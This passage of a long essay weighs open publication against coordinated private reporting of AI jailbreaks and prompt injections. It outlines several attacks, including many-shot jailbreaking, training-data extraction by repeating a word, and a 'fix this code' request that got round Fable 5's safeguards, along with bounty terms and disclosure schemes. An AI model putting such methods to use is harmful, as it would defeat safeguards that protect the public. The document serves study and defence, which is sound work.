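The companies blocked the suffixes in the paper, but anyone could run the program again to make more. Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, told *Wired* that the team had thousands of them. In June 2026, Willison (2026) was still wondering whether Anthropic had ever successfully dealt with this class of attack, though he thought its newer classifiers were relevant.

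### ChatGPT's training data, late 2023

The next major case came closest to standard computer security procedure. On July 11, 2023, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, several of them at Google DeepMind, found that asking ChatGPT to repeat a single word endlessly could make it print passages from its training data instead, including real people's contact details. This is a privacy attack rather than a jailbreak in the usual sense, because the request looks harmless and the danger is in the output. The team spent about $200 on queries and extracted more than 10,000 distinct passages that ChatGPT had memorised word for word.

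*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) was published on November 28, 90 days after the researchers told OpenAI about their findings on August 30. They also shared the findings with the makers of the open models in the study. Unlike Preamble's embargo, this one had a fixed end date and lasted until then.

The researchers distinguished the exploit from the weakness behind it. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, and in December 2023 users who tried it began to see a warning that the content might break OpenAI's rules. But ChatGPT would still have memorised passages from its training data, and someone might find another way to extract them. A 90-day wait was long enough to block the prompt but not to retrain the model on different data, so it mainly protected people from copies of this one attack.

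### Many-shot jailbreaking, April 2024

Anthropic found the next attack, many-shot jailbreaking, and had to choose whether to publish it even though it worked on Anthropic's own product. The attack uses the long inputs that newer models accept. An attacker fills the prompt with invented conversations, up to 256 in the published tests, in which an assistant answers harmful questions, and puts the real question at the end. The model tends to continue the pattern and answer it. The attack worked on Claude 2.0 and on models from OpenAI, Meta and Mistral.

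Anthropic first briefed other developers and academic researchers in confidence and added protections to its own systems. On April 2, 2024, it published the paper, together with a post explaining why:

- The attack was hard to fix, and Anthropic hoped that more researchers would help. (Extra safety training only raised the number of invented conversations an attacker needed.)
- It wanted developers to get used to sharing such findings with one another.
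- The attack was simple, and shorter versions had appeared in earlier research, so others would probably find it soon if they hadn't already.
- Anthropic did not think that current models posed catastrophic risks, but future ones might, so it was better to work on the problem early.

The reasoning about independent discovery resembles that of the suffix researchers. Anthropic's last reason differed because it depended on the date. By April 2026, the company considered a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too dangerous for general release because of its hacking skills.

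### The release of Claude Fable 5, June 2026

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, through Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. A public version followed less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to trusted Glasswing partners. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. When its classifiers detect a sensitive request, such as one about hacking or biology, they pass it to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8.

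Testers from the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations had spent thousands of hours in total helping Anthropic attack these safeguards. None found a universal jailbreak, which Anthropic defines here as a method that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. CyberScoop pointed out that the company didn't say in its launch announcement whether anyone had found a partial one.

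Shortly after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker known as Pliny the Liberator announced on X that he had "liberated" Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, he described a method that used several AI agents and posted screenshots of answers on hacking, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation, along with what he said was the system prompt.

Anthropic denied that Pliny had jailbroken Fable 5's safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that Pliny had got the model to answer requests it would normally refuse, a familiar weakness of nearly all language models, but had not bypassed the separate classifiers that guard against the worst misuse. It also found that Fable 5 had not produced some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information.

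Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days*, nevertheless treated the bypass as real. Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Getting a model to answer after it has refused is a jailbreak in the ordinary sense, even if the answer gives an attacker nothing new. Screenshots can't establish whether Pliny got anything dangerous, partly because Fable 5 passes some requests to another model. Anthropic could check its records, but it had an obvious interest in the result.

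### The Amazon report and the shutdown

Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, were testing Fable 5 in the same week. Amazon had not published their report, so the fullest outside description comes from Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security and a co-author of international standards on vulnerability disclosure. Anthropic had asked for her opinion. In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers took open-source code with known flaws, and new code they had planted flaws in, and asked the models to review it for security problems. Fable 5 refused, but it complied when they then asked it to fix the code. They turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs through several manual steps. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses.

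According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the finding. But on June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's. Fable 5 had been out for two days, so Anthropic had at most two days to deal with the report before the government learned of it.

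Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reported that at least five other companies also contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning. The two sides describe Friday, June 12 differently. An official said the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m., cited a national security threat without giving details, and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down.

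The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It put Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred any foreign national from accessing them, including people living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone, and they were offline by about 10 p.m.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, issued that evening, Anthropic called the finding a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak" that essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic thus published the outline of the technique before it had a fix, though customers could no longer use the model by then. It argued that applying the same standard to every company would stop almost all new releases.

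A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would never have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of dismissing it as isolated. The source was objecting to Anthropic's response to a report as much as to the flaw itself. Anthropic's choice of Moussouris as reviewer may have made things worse. *'Fix this code'* (Kahn, 2026) relays an Axios report that the administration regarded Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

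Pliny's claim and the Amazon report came within days of each other and are easy to confuse. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that the directive came after the government learned of the Amazon report. Reporting by Herrera and Nolan and by Axios supports this account, naming participants and describing a sequence of calls. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, writing for Mozilla's bounty programme 0DIN on June 16, called Pliny's viral post the "proximate cause" of the shutdown but offered no evidence that officials acted on it. The post may still have made officials more willing to believe that the safeguards were weak.

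### The new classifier and Fable 5's return

By June 15, about 100 security professionals had sided with Anthropic by signing an open letter that asked the government to lift the controls. They argued that other models, including Chinese ones, could review code in much the same way, and that the controls took a useful tool away from defenders. The letter is good evidence of how people in the field saw the decision. It is weaker evidence about the finding itself because most of the signatories had not read the Amazon report, as Luta Security acknowledged.

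Anthropic later tested this and reported that Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify the flaws that Fable 5 had found. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw. Every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and much less capable model. These are the company's own tests, but the results fit what Moussouris had reported after reading the paper.

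Anthropic sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones, and it describes the Amazon technique as a borderline case that reached this margin. So the researchers had obtained something that Fable 5 was supposed to block, even though anyone could get it from a weaker model. Moussouris rejected the word "bypass", arguing that finding, fixing and testing are what defenders do every day.

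Moussouris had also predicted that any attempt to fix the behaviour would make the model less useful for defence. Anthropic trained a new classifier anyway, working closely with the government. It blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, so her prediction was partly right. The 99% figure doesn't cover other ways of asking for the same help.

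Talks in Washington had stalled by June 16, according to Herrera and Nolan, but two days later Politico reported that the two sides were working on a deal. On June 26 the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations, and on June 30 it lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned on July 1, almost three weeks after the shutdown.

Anthropic also changed how it would handle future reports. It opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, to receive jailbreaks that unlock Fable 5's hacking abilities, and began drafting a shared scale for jailbreak severity with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also promised to investigate significant jailbreaks quickly and notify the government itself, whereas in June officials had heard about one from Amazon.

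## The case for publishing attacks openly

After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic invited people to send it serious jailbreaks. Some of the people most likely to find them would rather publish them. Pliny the Liberator, who announced his Fable 5 claim on X, has posted jailbreaks since 2023. In May 2024 he published one for OpenAI's GPT-4o about four hours after its launch. In VentureBeat's *An interview with the most prolific jailbreaker of ChatGPT* (2024), he called publishing jailbreaks "a public service" that does part of the companies' job for them. According to Infobae's *Prometía mayor seguridad* (2026), which cites *Time*, he began publishing after several companies ignored his private warnings.

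BT6, a group of 28 hackers that Pliny leads, takes the most uncompromising position. If the group can't release the data openly, it isn't interested, according to *Jailbreaking AGI*, Latent Space's notes to a podcast with Pliny and a colleague. Pliny stayed out of a $30,000 Anthropic bounty after demanding open data.

Some of his reasons conflict. He told VentureBeat that public testing is the best chance of finding and patching harmful flaws, but also that guardrails are largely fruitless and that removing them would probably be better. Someone who wants the guardrails to work needs a different argument for publishing attacks.

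### Carlini's rule

Nicholas Carlini, one of the researchers who extracted ChatGPT's training data, makes such an argument in *Why I attack* (2024). He wrote it after Ben Zhao, a computer scientist whose group's defences Carlini had broken, accused him of not caring about security. Carlini admits that he attacks systems mainly because he enjoys it, but he also thinks the work is necessary because "you can't fix something if you don't know it's broken".

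Carlini's rule for when to publish depends on how completely someone can fix the flaw. A website's owner can repair a bug for every visitor at once, so the finder should wait. If someone breaks a widely used cipher, no repair can protect the encrypted files that other people have already downloaded. Waiting only lets more people rely on the broken cipher, so the finder should publish immediately. Carlini applied this rule to Glaze, a tool from Zhao's group that adds noise to artists' images to spoil them as training data. Artists can't recall images they have posted, so each day of delay would have exposed more images.

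He has followed the rule when it meant keeping quiet. As a student at Berkeley, he found that he could change other students' enrolment, but he did not disclose this publicly for four years because the people who had built the system were gone, a repair would have been slow, and students couldn't stop using it. He also gave OpenAI 90 days before publishing the training-data attack, because the company could change its interface. But when a flaw belongs to a new class, he publishes even after the developers have fixed the examples he found, so that others don't repeat the mistake. He did this with flaws in browser extensions that affected millions of users.

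The rule depends on whether the developer can fix the flaw and whether the people at risk can protect themselves once they know about it. A company that learns about a prompt injection can stop its assistant from sending email, much as an artist can stop relying on Glaze. A jailbreak that draws out instructions for a weapon mostly endangers strangers, who can do no more to protect themselves than the Berkeley students could. Carlini's argument is therefore much stronger for publishing injections than for publishing the most dangerous jailbreaks.

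In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini wrote that he was leaving Google DeepMind partly because getting papers approved had become much harder. He argued that research on flaws in machine learning "should be open by default". He joined Anthropic, where he thought people shared his views on publishing security research.

### Defences that depend on secrecy

The oldest argument for openness comes from cryptography. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures everything except the key. An army can change a key in minutes, but replacing a cipher takes far longer. Cryptographers still follow this principle. When NIST chooses a new encryption standard, entrants must publish their designs so that rivals can try to break them.

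*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) applies this reasoning to AI. For a language model, Kerckhoffs's principle means a developer should assume attackers know the system prompt, the design of the classifiers and every technique in the catalogues. If a product is safe only until an attacker thinks of role play, its safety depends on a secret the developer can't keep.

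The analogy is imperfect because a language model has no equivalent of the key, a small secret that the developer could replace after a leak to make the system safe again. Kerckhoffs's principle also concerns how to build a system, not what to do about one that is already in use and fails the test. Hall, Mundahl and Park acknowledge that security researchers widely prefer to tell some people about a flaw before others, though they expect it to become public eventually. The principle is a good argument against permanent secrecy, but a weak one against delaying publication by a month.

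### What attackers already know

If attackers already know a technique, not publishing it mostly keeps it from defenders. Daniel Miessler, a security consultant, makes this case in *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC* (2025), a reply to Disesdi Susanna Cox, who had argued that publishing injection prompts endangers the clients of the testers who use them. According to Miessler, anyone attacking well-defended systems at scale has long known how to write software that combines and revises attack texts. He adds that he and many others can now get an AI model to build such software from one prompt.

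Others may also find an attack independently. Carlini and his colleagues worked out how to steal part of a ChatGPT model through OpenAI's interface, and waited for OpenAI to fix the problem before publishing. Another team that had found the same attack published it a week later. The researchers who developed adversarial suffixes and many-shot jailbreaking expected others to find their methods.

However, this shows only that skilled attackers would manage without the catalogues. A beginner who can copy a prompt but couldn't have invented it still benefits from them. Also, not every method circulates freely. The Indian Express' *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* reports that some people hoard new jailbreaks so that companies won't block them. They evidently expect publicity to lead to fixes, which supports publishing.

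### What a deployer can test

Thousands of companies build products on models they didn't make. The models' developers can't test those products for them, because each company adds its own system prompt, data and tools. Engineers who have never heard of instructions hidden in white text probably won't test for them. They can learn which attacks to try from public catalogues, and use tools such as garak to repeat the tests after every update.

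Whether or not publishing an attack is wise, it doesn't fix the attack, so well-known attacks are still worth testing for. Pliny told VentureBeat that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could revive it with a few retries or changed words. The same article reports that OpenAI patched his GPT-4o prompt, though the patch may have blocked only that variant. His account isn't systematic evidence, but Shen and colleagues' 2023 tests of reworded jailbreaks support it.

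Even an attack that almost never works can matter. Suppose a well-known injection has a 1% chance of fooling a company's email assistant, and an attacker sends it to all 500 employees. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 99%. A tester who saw the same attack fail ten times in a row would probably have concluded that it no longer worked.

Passing a test made of known attacks proves much less than failing one, because the attacks are static and don't adapt to the defence. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) call such testing a flawed way to judge a defence, and Carlini argues in *Why I attack* that only attacks designed for the defence in question matter. One response is to publish adaptive attacks. *Gandalf the Red* (2025) describes an online game in which players attack defended models, and releases 279,000 of the players' prompts. Once published,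 though, those prompts are also a fixed list, and withstanding them is the minimum a product should achieve.

Sander Schulhoff, who co-organised HackAPrompt, argues in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit* that automated attack tools always find thousands of prompts that work, whatever the model, so a company learns little by paying for another demonstration. This is a fair objection to testing only whether someone can fool the model. It is weaker if the company wants to know what its product does once the model is fooled, or whether an attack it blocked last month works again after an update. Schulhoff accepts that the tools can help when companies use them in specific ways.

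### Independent evidence and pressure to act

Buyers and governments also need evidence from someone other than the seller. Otherwise, people have to take sides without it, as most signatories of the open letter about Fable 5 did.

Even some opponents of publishing attack texts accept part of this argument. The research organisation TAIRC, in *Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual*, wants exact texts kept in restricted records, but concedes that vendors and institutions have used security as an excuse to hide embarrassing results. It cites a competition that NIST analysed in March 2026, in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attacks on 13 leading models and broke every model at least once. Knowing that result is enough for a buyer to dismiss any supplier who promises complete protection, but researchers who want to check the result need some access to the successful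 prompts.

The last argument is that publicity makes developers act. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University quoted by All About Circuits, argues that hiding a flaw makes it less likely to be fixed and more likely to be exploited. Private reports have gone unanswered. A researcher at the security company Adversa found that a web page with encrypted instructions could make xAI's Grok leak users' chats. xAI learned of the problem in June 2026, but Grok was still leaking data when journalists reported it in August, according to SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026).

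Publishing an attack doesn't guarantee a fix, though. OpenAI was privately warned about prompt injection four months before the attack became public in 2022, and developers still had no reliable fix when it did. Pressure can also lead to a fix that hinders users, as Techzine's *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook* predicted Fable 5's new classifier would.

### The React2Shell objection

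The main objection to open publication comes from ordinary software, where exploit code (a working program that uses a flaw) can help attackers before anyone has repaired their systems. A recent example is React2Shell, a flaw in React Server Components, which many websites use to build pages on their servers. It let attackers run commands on a server without logging in and received the maximum severity score of 10.

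Douglas McKee of the security company Rapid7 uses this case in SC Media's *The case for publishing proof-of-concept code in an AI world*, even though he supports publication. In his telling, attackers used public exploit code to target more than 50 organisations within hours. The dated records show a different order of events:

| Date in 2025 (US time) | Event |
|---|---|
| November 29 | Lachlan Davidson reports the flaw privately to Meta, React's original developer |
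| December 3 | The developers announce the flaw and release a patch; within hours, attackers are scanning for vulnerable servers and trying to break in |
| December 4 | The first genuine public exploit appears, about 30 hours after the announcement |
| December 5 | Davidson publishes his own exploit code, and a version appears for Metasploit, a widely used attack toolkit; the US government's cybersecurity agency confirms real attacks |

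Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* records the first attempts to exploit React2Shell, and Paganini (2025), in *AWS*, reports Amazon's finding that groups linked to China were among the attackers. In *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025), Davidson warned that much of the exploit code circulating at first was fake. Rapid7's *React2Shell (CVE-2025-55182)* (2025) confirms that a working exploit was public by the afternoon of December 4.

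So attackers started before they had working public code. They may have studied the patch, which shows what the developers changed, though some of the early attempts probably relied on fake exploits and failed. Withholding the exploit would not have prevented the rush, but it might have kept out less skilled attackers, who, as McKee admits, run public code they don't understand. *Multiple Threat Actors Rapidly Exploit React2Shell* (2026), from Japan's computer emergency team, JPCERT/CC, describes a case in which several attackers exploited the flaw within a short time and one result was a defaced website.

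### Publishing when there is no complete patch

Supporters of publication can reply that React's users had a patch from the first day, and that news of the attacks gave them a reason to install it quickly. Language models differ from React in ways that help both sides of the argument. The developer of a hosted model can block a published prompt for every user at once, without waiting for thousands of companies to update their servers. But developers have no patch that stops the technique itself, and they can't update copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

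Apostol Vassilev of NIST has proved that for any finite set of guardrails, some prompt gets past them. According to Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* (2026), he recommends constantly searching for new attacks, updating after each discovery, and preparing to limit the damage, so that finding a new attack takes more resources than attackers have. A published prompt helps the developer with the update, but until the update arrives, attackers can use the prompt without having to search for one themselves.

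Cox argues that disclosure makes things worse because there is no patch, and blocking even 50,000 prompts would leave almost endless variations. Miessler replies that defences stopping 50% to 90% of attacks would still reduce the risk a great deal, and that people need to understand the attacks to build such defences. His percentages are illustrative, but the reasoning holds for any company that can change its product's permissions or filters.

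The lack of a complete patch therefore strengthens the case for explaining a technique publicly, because an embargo would have no natural end and deployers can reduce their exposure even without a patch. It weakens the case for posting a prompt that works on a particular product today, because an attacker can often reword the prompt once it is blocked. Exploit code for the React vulnerability, by contrast, became less useful with every server patched.

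Many practitioners who defend openness already work roughly this way. Miessler says the testers he knows share techniques but withhold the exact prompts that beat their clients' systems. In 2019, during the argument over GPT-2, researchers at the security company Endgame wrote in *Why we release our security research*, now on Elastic's site, that they published a defence alongside each attack and believed in warning affected parties first. BT6 requires the data to be open, which leaves much less room for withholding anything.

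## The case for private reporting and restricted detail

Other researchers would hold back much more than BT6. Some want AI companies to adopt coordinated disclosure as the software industry practises it. Others would release only test results for the most dangerous jailbreaks, such as one that reliably draws out instructions for a biological weapon, and would never publish the working details. A researcher could combine these positions by describing a technique in general terms once the embargo ends but never releasing the exact prompts.

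### Proposals for coordinated disclosure

In 2024, *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI*, by Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, proposed adapting the software industry's disclosure process to AI, where flaw reporting was still ad hoc. Shayne Longpre, a PhD candidate at MIT, and 33 co-authors published a fuller plan in March 2025. Longpre, quoted in MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, described the existing situation as "a little bit of the Wild West". Some people post jailbreaks on X. Others tell one company about a jailbreak that affects many, or keep quiet because they fear a ban or prosecution for breaking the terms of use.

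Longpre and Appel (2025) summarise the plan in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*. Researchers would fill in a standard report that identifies the system, explains how to reproduce the flaw and lists the policies it violates. If the flaw is in a model's answers, the report should also state how often the bad answers occur, so that a developer can tell a reliable jailbreak from one that worked by chance. Developers would accept anonymous reports, pay for reports of safety flaws as well as security flaws, and promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. A new Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected organisation. It would also set embargo lengths for sensitive flaws and handle requests for extensions.

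*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) applies similar ideas to jailbreaks. Rich Barton-Cooper manages research at MATS, an AI safety organisation, and Adam Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak. He included screenshots of several harmful answers, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. The company, now SpaceXAI, was also slow to repair Grok after Adversa's warning in 2026, which suggests that the lack of response wasn't unusual, though one unanswered email doesn't establish how the company treats reports in general.

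Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask developers to do four things now:

- Narrow their non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). These would still cover harmful answers and full prompts, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or at the end of an embargo. They could also tell governments and other affected developers.
- Publish the rubric they use to grade jailbreaks, in enough detail for an outside expert to apply it, and ideally let researchers appeal to an independent expert.
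- Keep reporting channels open all year and cover many kinds of harm, instead of running a bounty for a month or two on one product.
- Regularly share jailbreak data and fixes with one another.

Later, an independent clearing house would take over much of this work. It would vet the people who submit jailbreaks, grade every submission by the same standard, and notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at once. After the embargo, it would pay the finders with money from the developers and help them publish. It would also release figures on how many jailbreaks each model had, how serious they were, and how long the fixes took.

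BT6 would probably reject this plan because it would keep full prompts confidential. But the plan would give a researcher who found a serious jailbreak the right to say so publicly, a right the main bounty programmes don't give.

### FLARE-AI and CERT/CC

Some of the systems needed for sharing reports already exist. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 reporting systems run by developers, security organisations and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports, nine allowed public disclosure, and eight coordinated with other organisations. Their forms had between seven and 53 fields. The researchers found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same flaw. Someone who wants to warn a dozen companies may therefore need a day or more to fill in all the forms, according to *AI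 Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026).

FLARE-AI replaces these forms with one. The person reporting a flaw first states whether it has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it involves such material, FLARE-AI directs the person to the proper authorities and does not take the report, because even possessing the evidence may be a crime. Otherwise, the person fills in six required fields and any optional ones they like. The software turns the answers into a machine-readable report and suggests recipients. The person chooses among them, and by default FLARE-AI keeps no copy of the report.

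Private reports can go to CERT/CC. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, reports from FLARE-AI enter VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate disclosure. Specialists review each report and, if it merits action, contact the affected developers and the companies that build on their models. They can also publish a note about the flaw and give it a CVE number, the standard label for a known software vulnerability.

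When FLARE-AI was released in July 2026, it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations. It also can't make a developer respond. If Barton-Cooper had been able to use it in 2025, xAI might still have ignored him. CERT/CC would have had more leverage if it had taken the case, because it doesn't normally wait for a patch before publishing.

### What developers accept

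OpenAI and Anthropic pay for universal jailbreaks that defeat their biological safeguards, but researchers must apply to take part and sign an NDA. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) made its programme permanent, doubled the top reward to $50,000 and added GPT-5.6. To win the previous round, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), entrants needed a single prompt that got answers to all five test questions in a new chat without triggering moderation. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026), dated March 16, offers up to $35,000 and free access to a model with the current classifiers. Anthropic sets the amount using an internal rubric for how detailed and accurate the answers are.

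Both companies exclude jailbreaks from their public bounties. OpenAI (2026) opened a safety bounty in March for problems such as prompt injections that hijack a user's agent. It may make exceptions for other flaws that lead directly to harm and have a specific remedy. An injection must work at least half the time to qualify. One that works 40% of the time wouldn't, yet an attacker who tried it on five users would have about a 92% chance of hijacking at least one of their agents, if the attempts were independent.

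Anthropic's public bug bounty policy, dated May 7, covers flaws in its infrastructure and code, and lists an email address for reporting jailbreaks. After the Fable 5 shutdown, Anthropic also opened its HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that unlock the model's hacking abilities. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, anyone can use this channel without signing an NDA, though Anthropic doesn't pay for reports.

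What researchers can say about their findings depends on the programme:

| Programme | What they may publish | Whether they may tell another affected developer |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, biological jailbreaks | Nothing about prompts, answers, findings or communications (April 2026 terms) | Unclear |
| Anthropic, biological jailbreaks | Only that the programme exists and that they take part, unless Anthropic consents to more | Unclear |
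| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks | Their findings, after agreeing the timing with Anthropic | Yes |
| Anthropic, infrastructure and code | Their findings, after written confirmation from Anthropic | Yes, if the other developer has a similar flaw |

Anthropic's bug bounty policy has some of the more generous terms and supports researchers' right to publish. Unlike a traditional embargo, however, it sets no date after which they can publish without Anthropic's confirmation. The biological programme bars participants from discussing even jailbreaks that Anthropic has already fixed.

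The companies have fewer reservations about ordinary software flaws. Google's *Expanding Transparency* announces that the company will automatically publish a report 30 days after the fix if the report was submitted on or after December 1, 2026 and earned at least $10,000. Under OpenAI's new rates, covered in Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026), an exceptional software vulnerability can earn more than three times the top reward for a biological jailbreak.

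Other leading developers have no comparable channel for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they run. Google says that fixing jailbreaks takes long-term work across several disciplines, and it relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried both tools, a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe" and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither had a place to explain how a jailbreak worked, and Google didn't promise to act on a report.

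### Legal protection for researchers

Testing a model for dangerous answers usually requires breaking the developer's usage policy. Longpre and Appel add that terms of service may ban "reverse engineering" or automated data collection, which could cover much of this research. They want developers to offer a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action without evidence that a researcher broke the agreed rules.

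Anthropic's bug bounty policy contains such a promise, but Anthropic alone decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. The promise covers research on "vulnerabilities" that follows the policy, and the policy puts jailbreaks out of scope. So a researcher who emails a jailbreak to the address in the policy can't be sure of protection.

A company's promise doesn't bind prosecutors or other companies either, so some researchers also want protection in law. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026), published by the disclosure advocacy project Disclose.io, found no safe harbour for AI-assisted security research in ten US state bills on frontier AI. Such research uses a model to find software flaws, which isn't the same as jailbreaking the model. The bills regulate developers and don't ban this research, but they don't settle the uncertainty that Longpre described in 2025.

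### Publishing results without the prompts

Supporters of permanent restriction point out that a patch can't undo every harm. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, others could use it to collect dangerous information before the developer blocks it, and they would still have that information after the fix. The prompt might also work on another company's model or, with a few words changed, on the patched model.

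FAR.AI follows this reasoning in its own publications. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) reports July tests of leading models against combinations of common jailbreak techniques, and has two versions. The public version describes the method, the types of technique and the results, but leaves out operational details that might enable misuse. Before releasing it, the team gave frontier developers the unredacted version so that they could correct errors and improve their safeguards. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, frontier developers and established security researchers can request the unredacted version by giving their name, organisation and intended use.

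The public version reports that finding a universal jailbreak with the team's tools cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. A jailbreak counted as universal if it worked on more than 75% of the harmful requests in at least one domain. The same tests found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. These results let buyers compare products and put pressure on developers with poor results to improve, without anyone publishing a working prompt.

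Outsiders can't rerun the attacks, though, so they have to trust FAR.AI's account of them. FAR.AI gives them some reason to, because it checked its automated judge against human labels on 600 answers and reports both that the two agreed 89% of the time and that the judge missed nearly a quarter of the real jailbreaks. Independent researchers who want to check more must persuade FAR.AI that they are "established", which could be difficult for a skilled hobbyist.

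Redaction also can't keep the underlying methods secret. Timm and colleagues took most of their techniques from papers, code repositories and online forums, then adapted them because they expected developers to have patched the exact prompts in circulation. Skilled attackers could do the same. The redaction mainly keeps finished prompts from people who couldn't write their own, which matters most if the prompts get a model to help with weapons.

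Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of hacking jailbreaks also treats secrecy as a safeguard. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public technique gets the full score and one that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets zero, so publishing a jailbreak can raise its severity rating. This is a reasonable measure of immediate danger, but a score of zero is right only if nobody else has found the technique. Carlini and his colleagues kept their attack on OpenAI's interface private, and another team found it anyway.

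### What an embargo can wait for

The evaluation organisation Transluce makes advance notice depend partly on whether a fix is possible. Its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* reserves the usual software procedure for flaws that could soon cause harm and have a specific, feasible technical fix. The policy includes universal jailbreaks in this group but classes most other safeguard weaknesses as "behavioral flaws".

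It is debatable whether universal jailbreaks belong there. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, and that some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Fable 5's new classifier partly supports them. Anthropic had it ready within three weeks, and it blocked the technique in the Amazon report, but not necessarily others. An embargo of a few weeks can therefore give developers enough time to block the reported method, but they shouldn't expect that fix to remove the underlying weakness.

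A deadline is still useful when no fix arrives, because under Barton-Cooper and Gleave's plan a researcher could then describe the problem in general terms. That would embarrass a slow developer without giving attackers a finished prompt. This works best for complicated jailbreaks. The technique in the Amazon report was so simple that Anthropic's one-sentence description revealed most of it.

### Flaws that affect several developers

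If a jailbreak works on several companies' models and the researcher who finds it tells only one, that company may fix it and agree to publication while the others remain vulnerable. NDAs make this more likely, since a researcher who has reported a jailbreak to OpenAI or Anthropic may not be free to warn anyone else. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's exception for other affected developers would solve this problem with little harm to the public.

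Telling every affected developer means the embargo has to last long enough for the slowest one, and each extra recipient could leak the details. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that a central collection of unpatched flaws would attract attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI doesn't store reports. Avoiding such a collection would be harder for a clearing house that grades jailbreaks, because its experts would need to see the prompts and answers.

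Developers could also share reports directly with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among members including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to disclose how much its members use the agreement. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell whether a report to one member is likely to reach the others.

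### Whose interests secrecy serves

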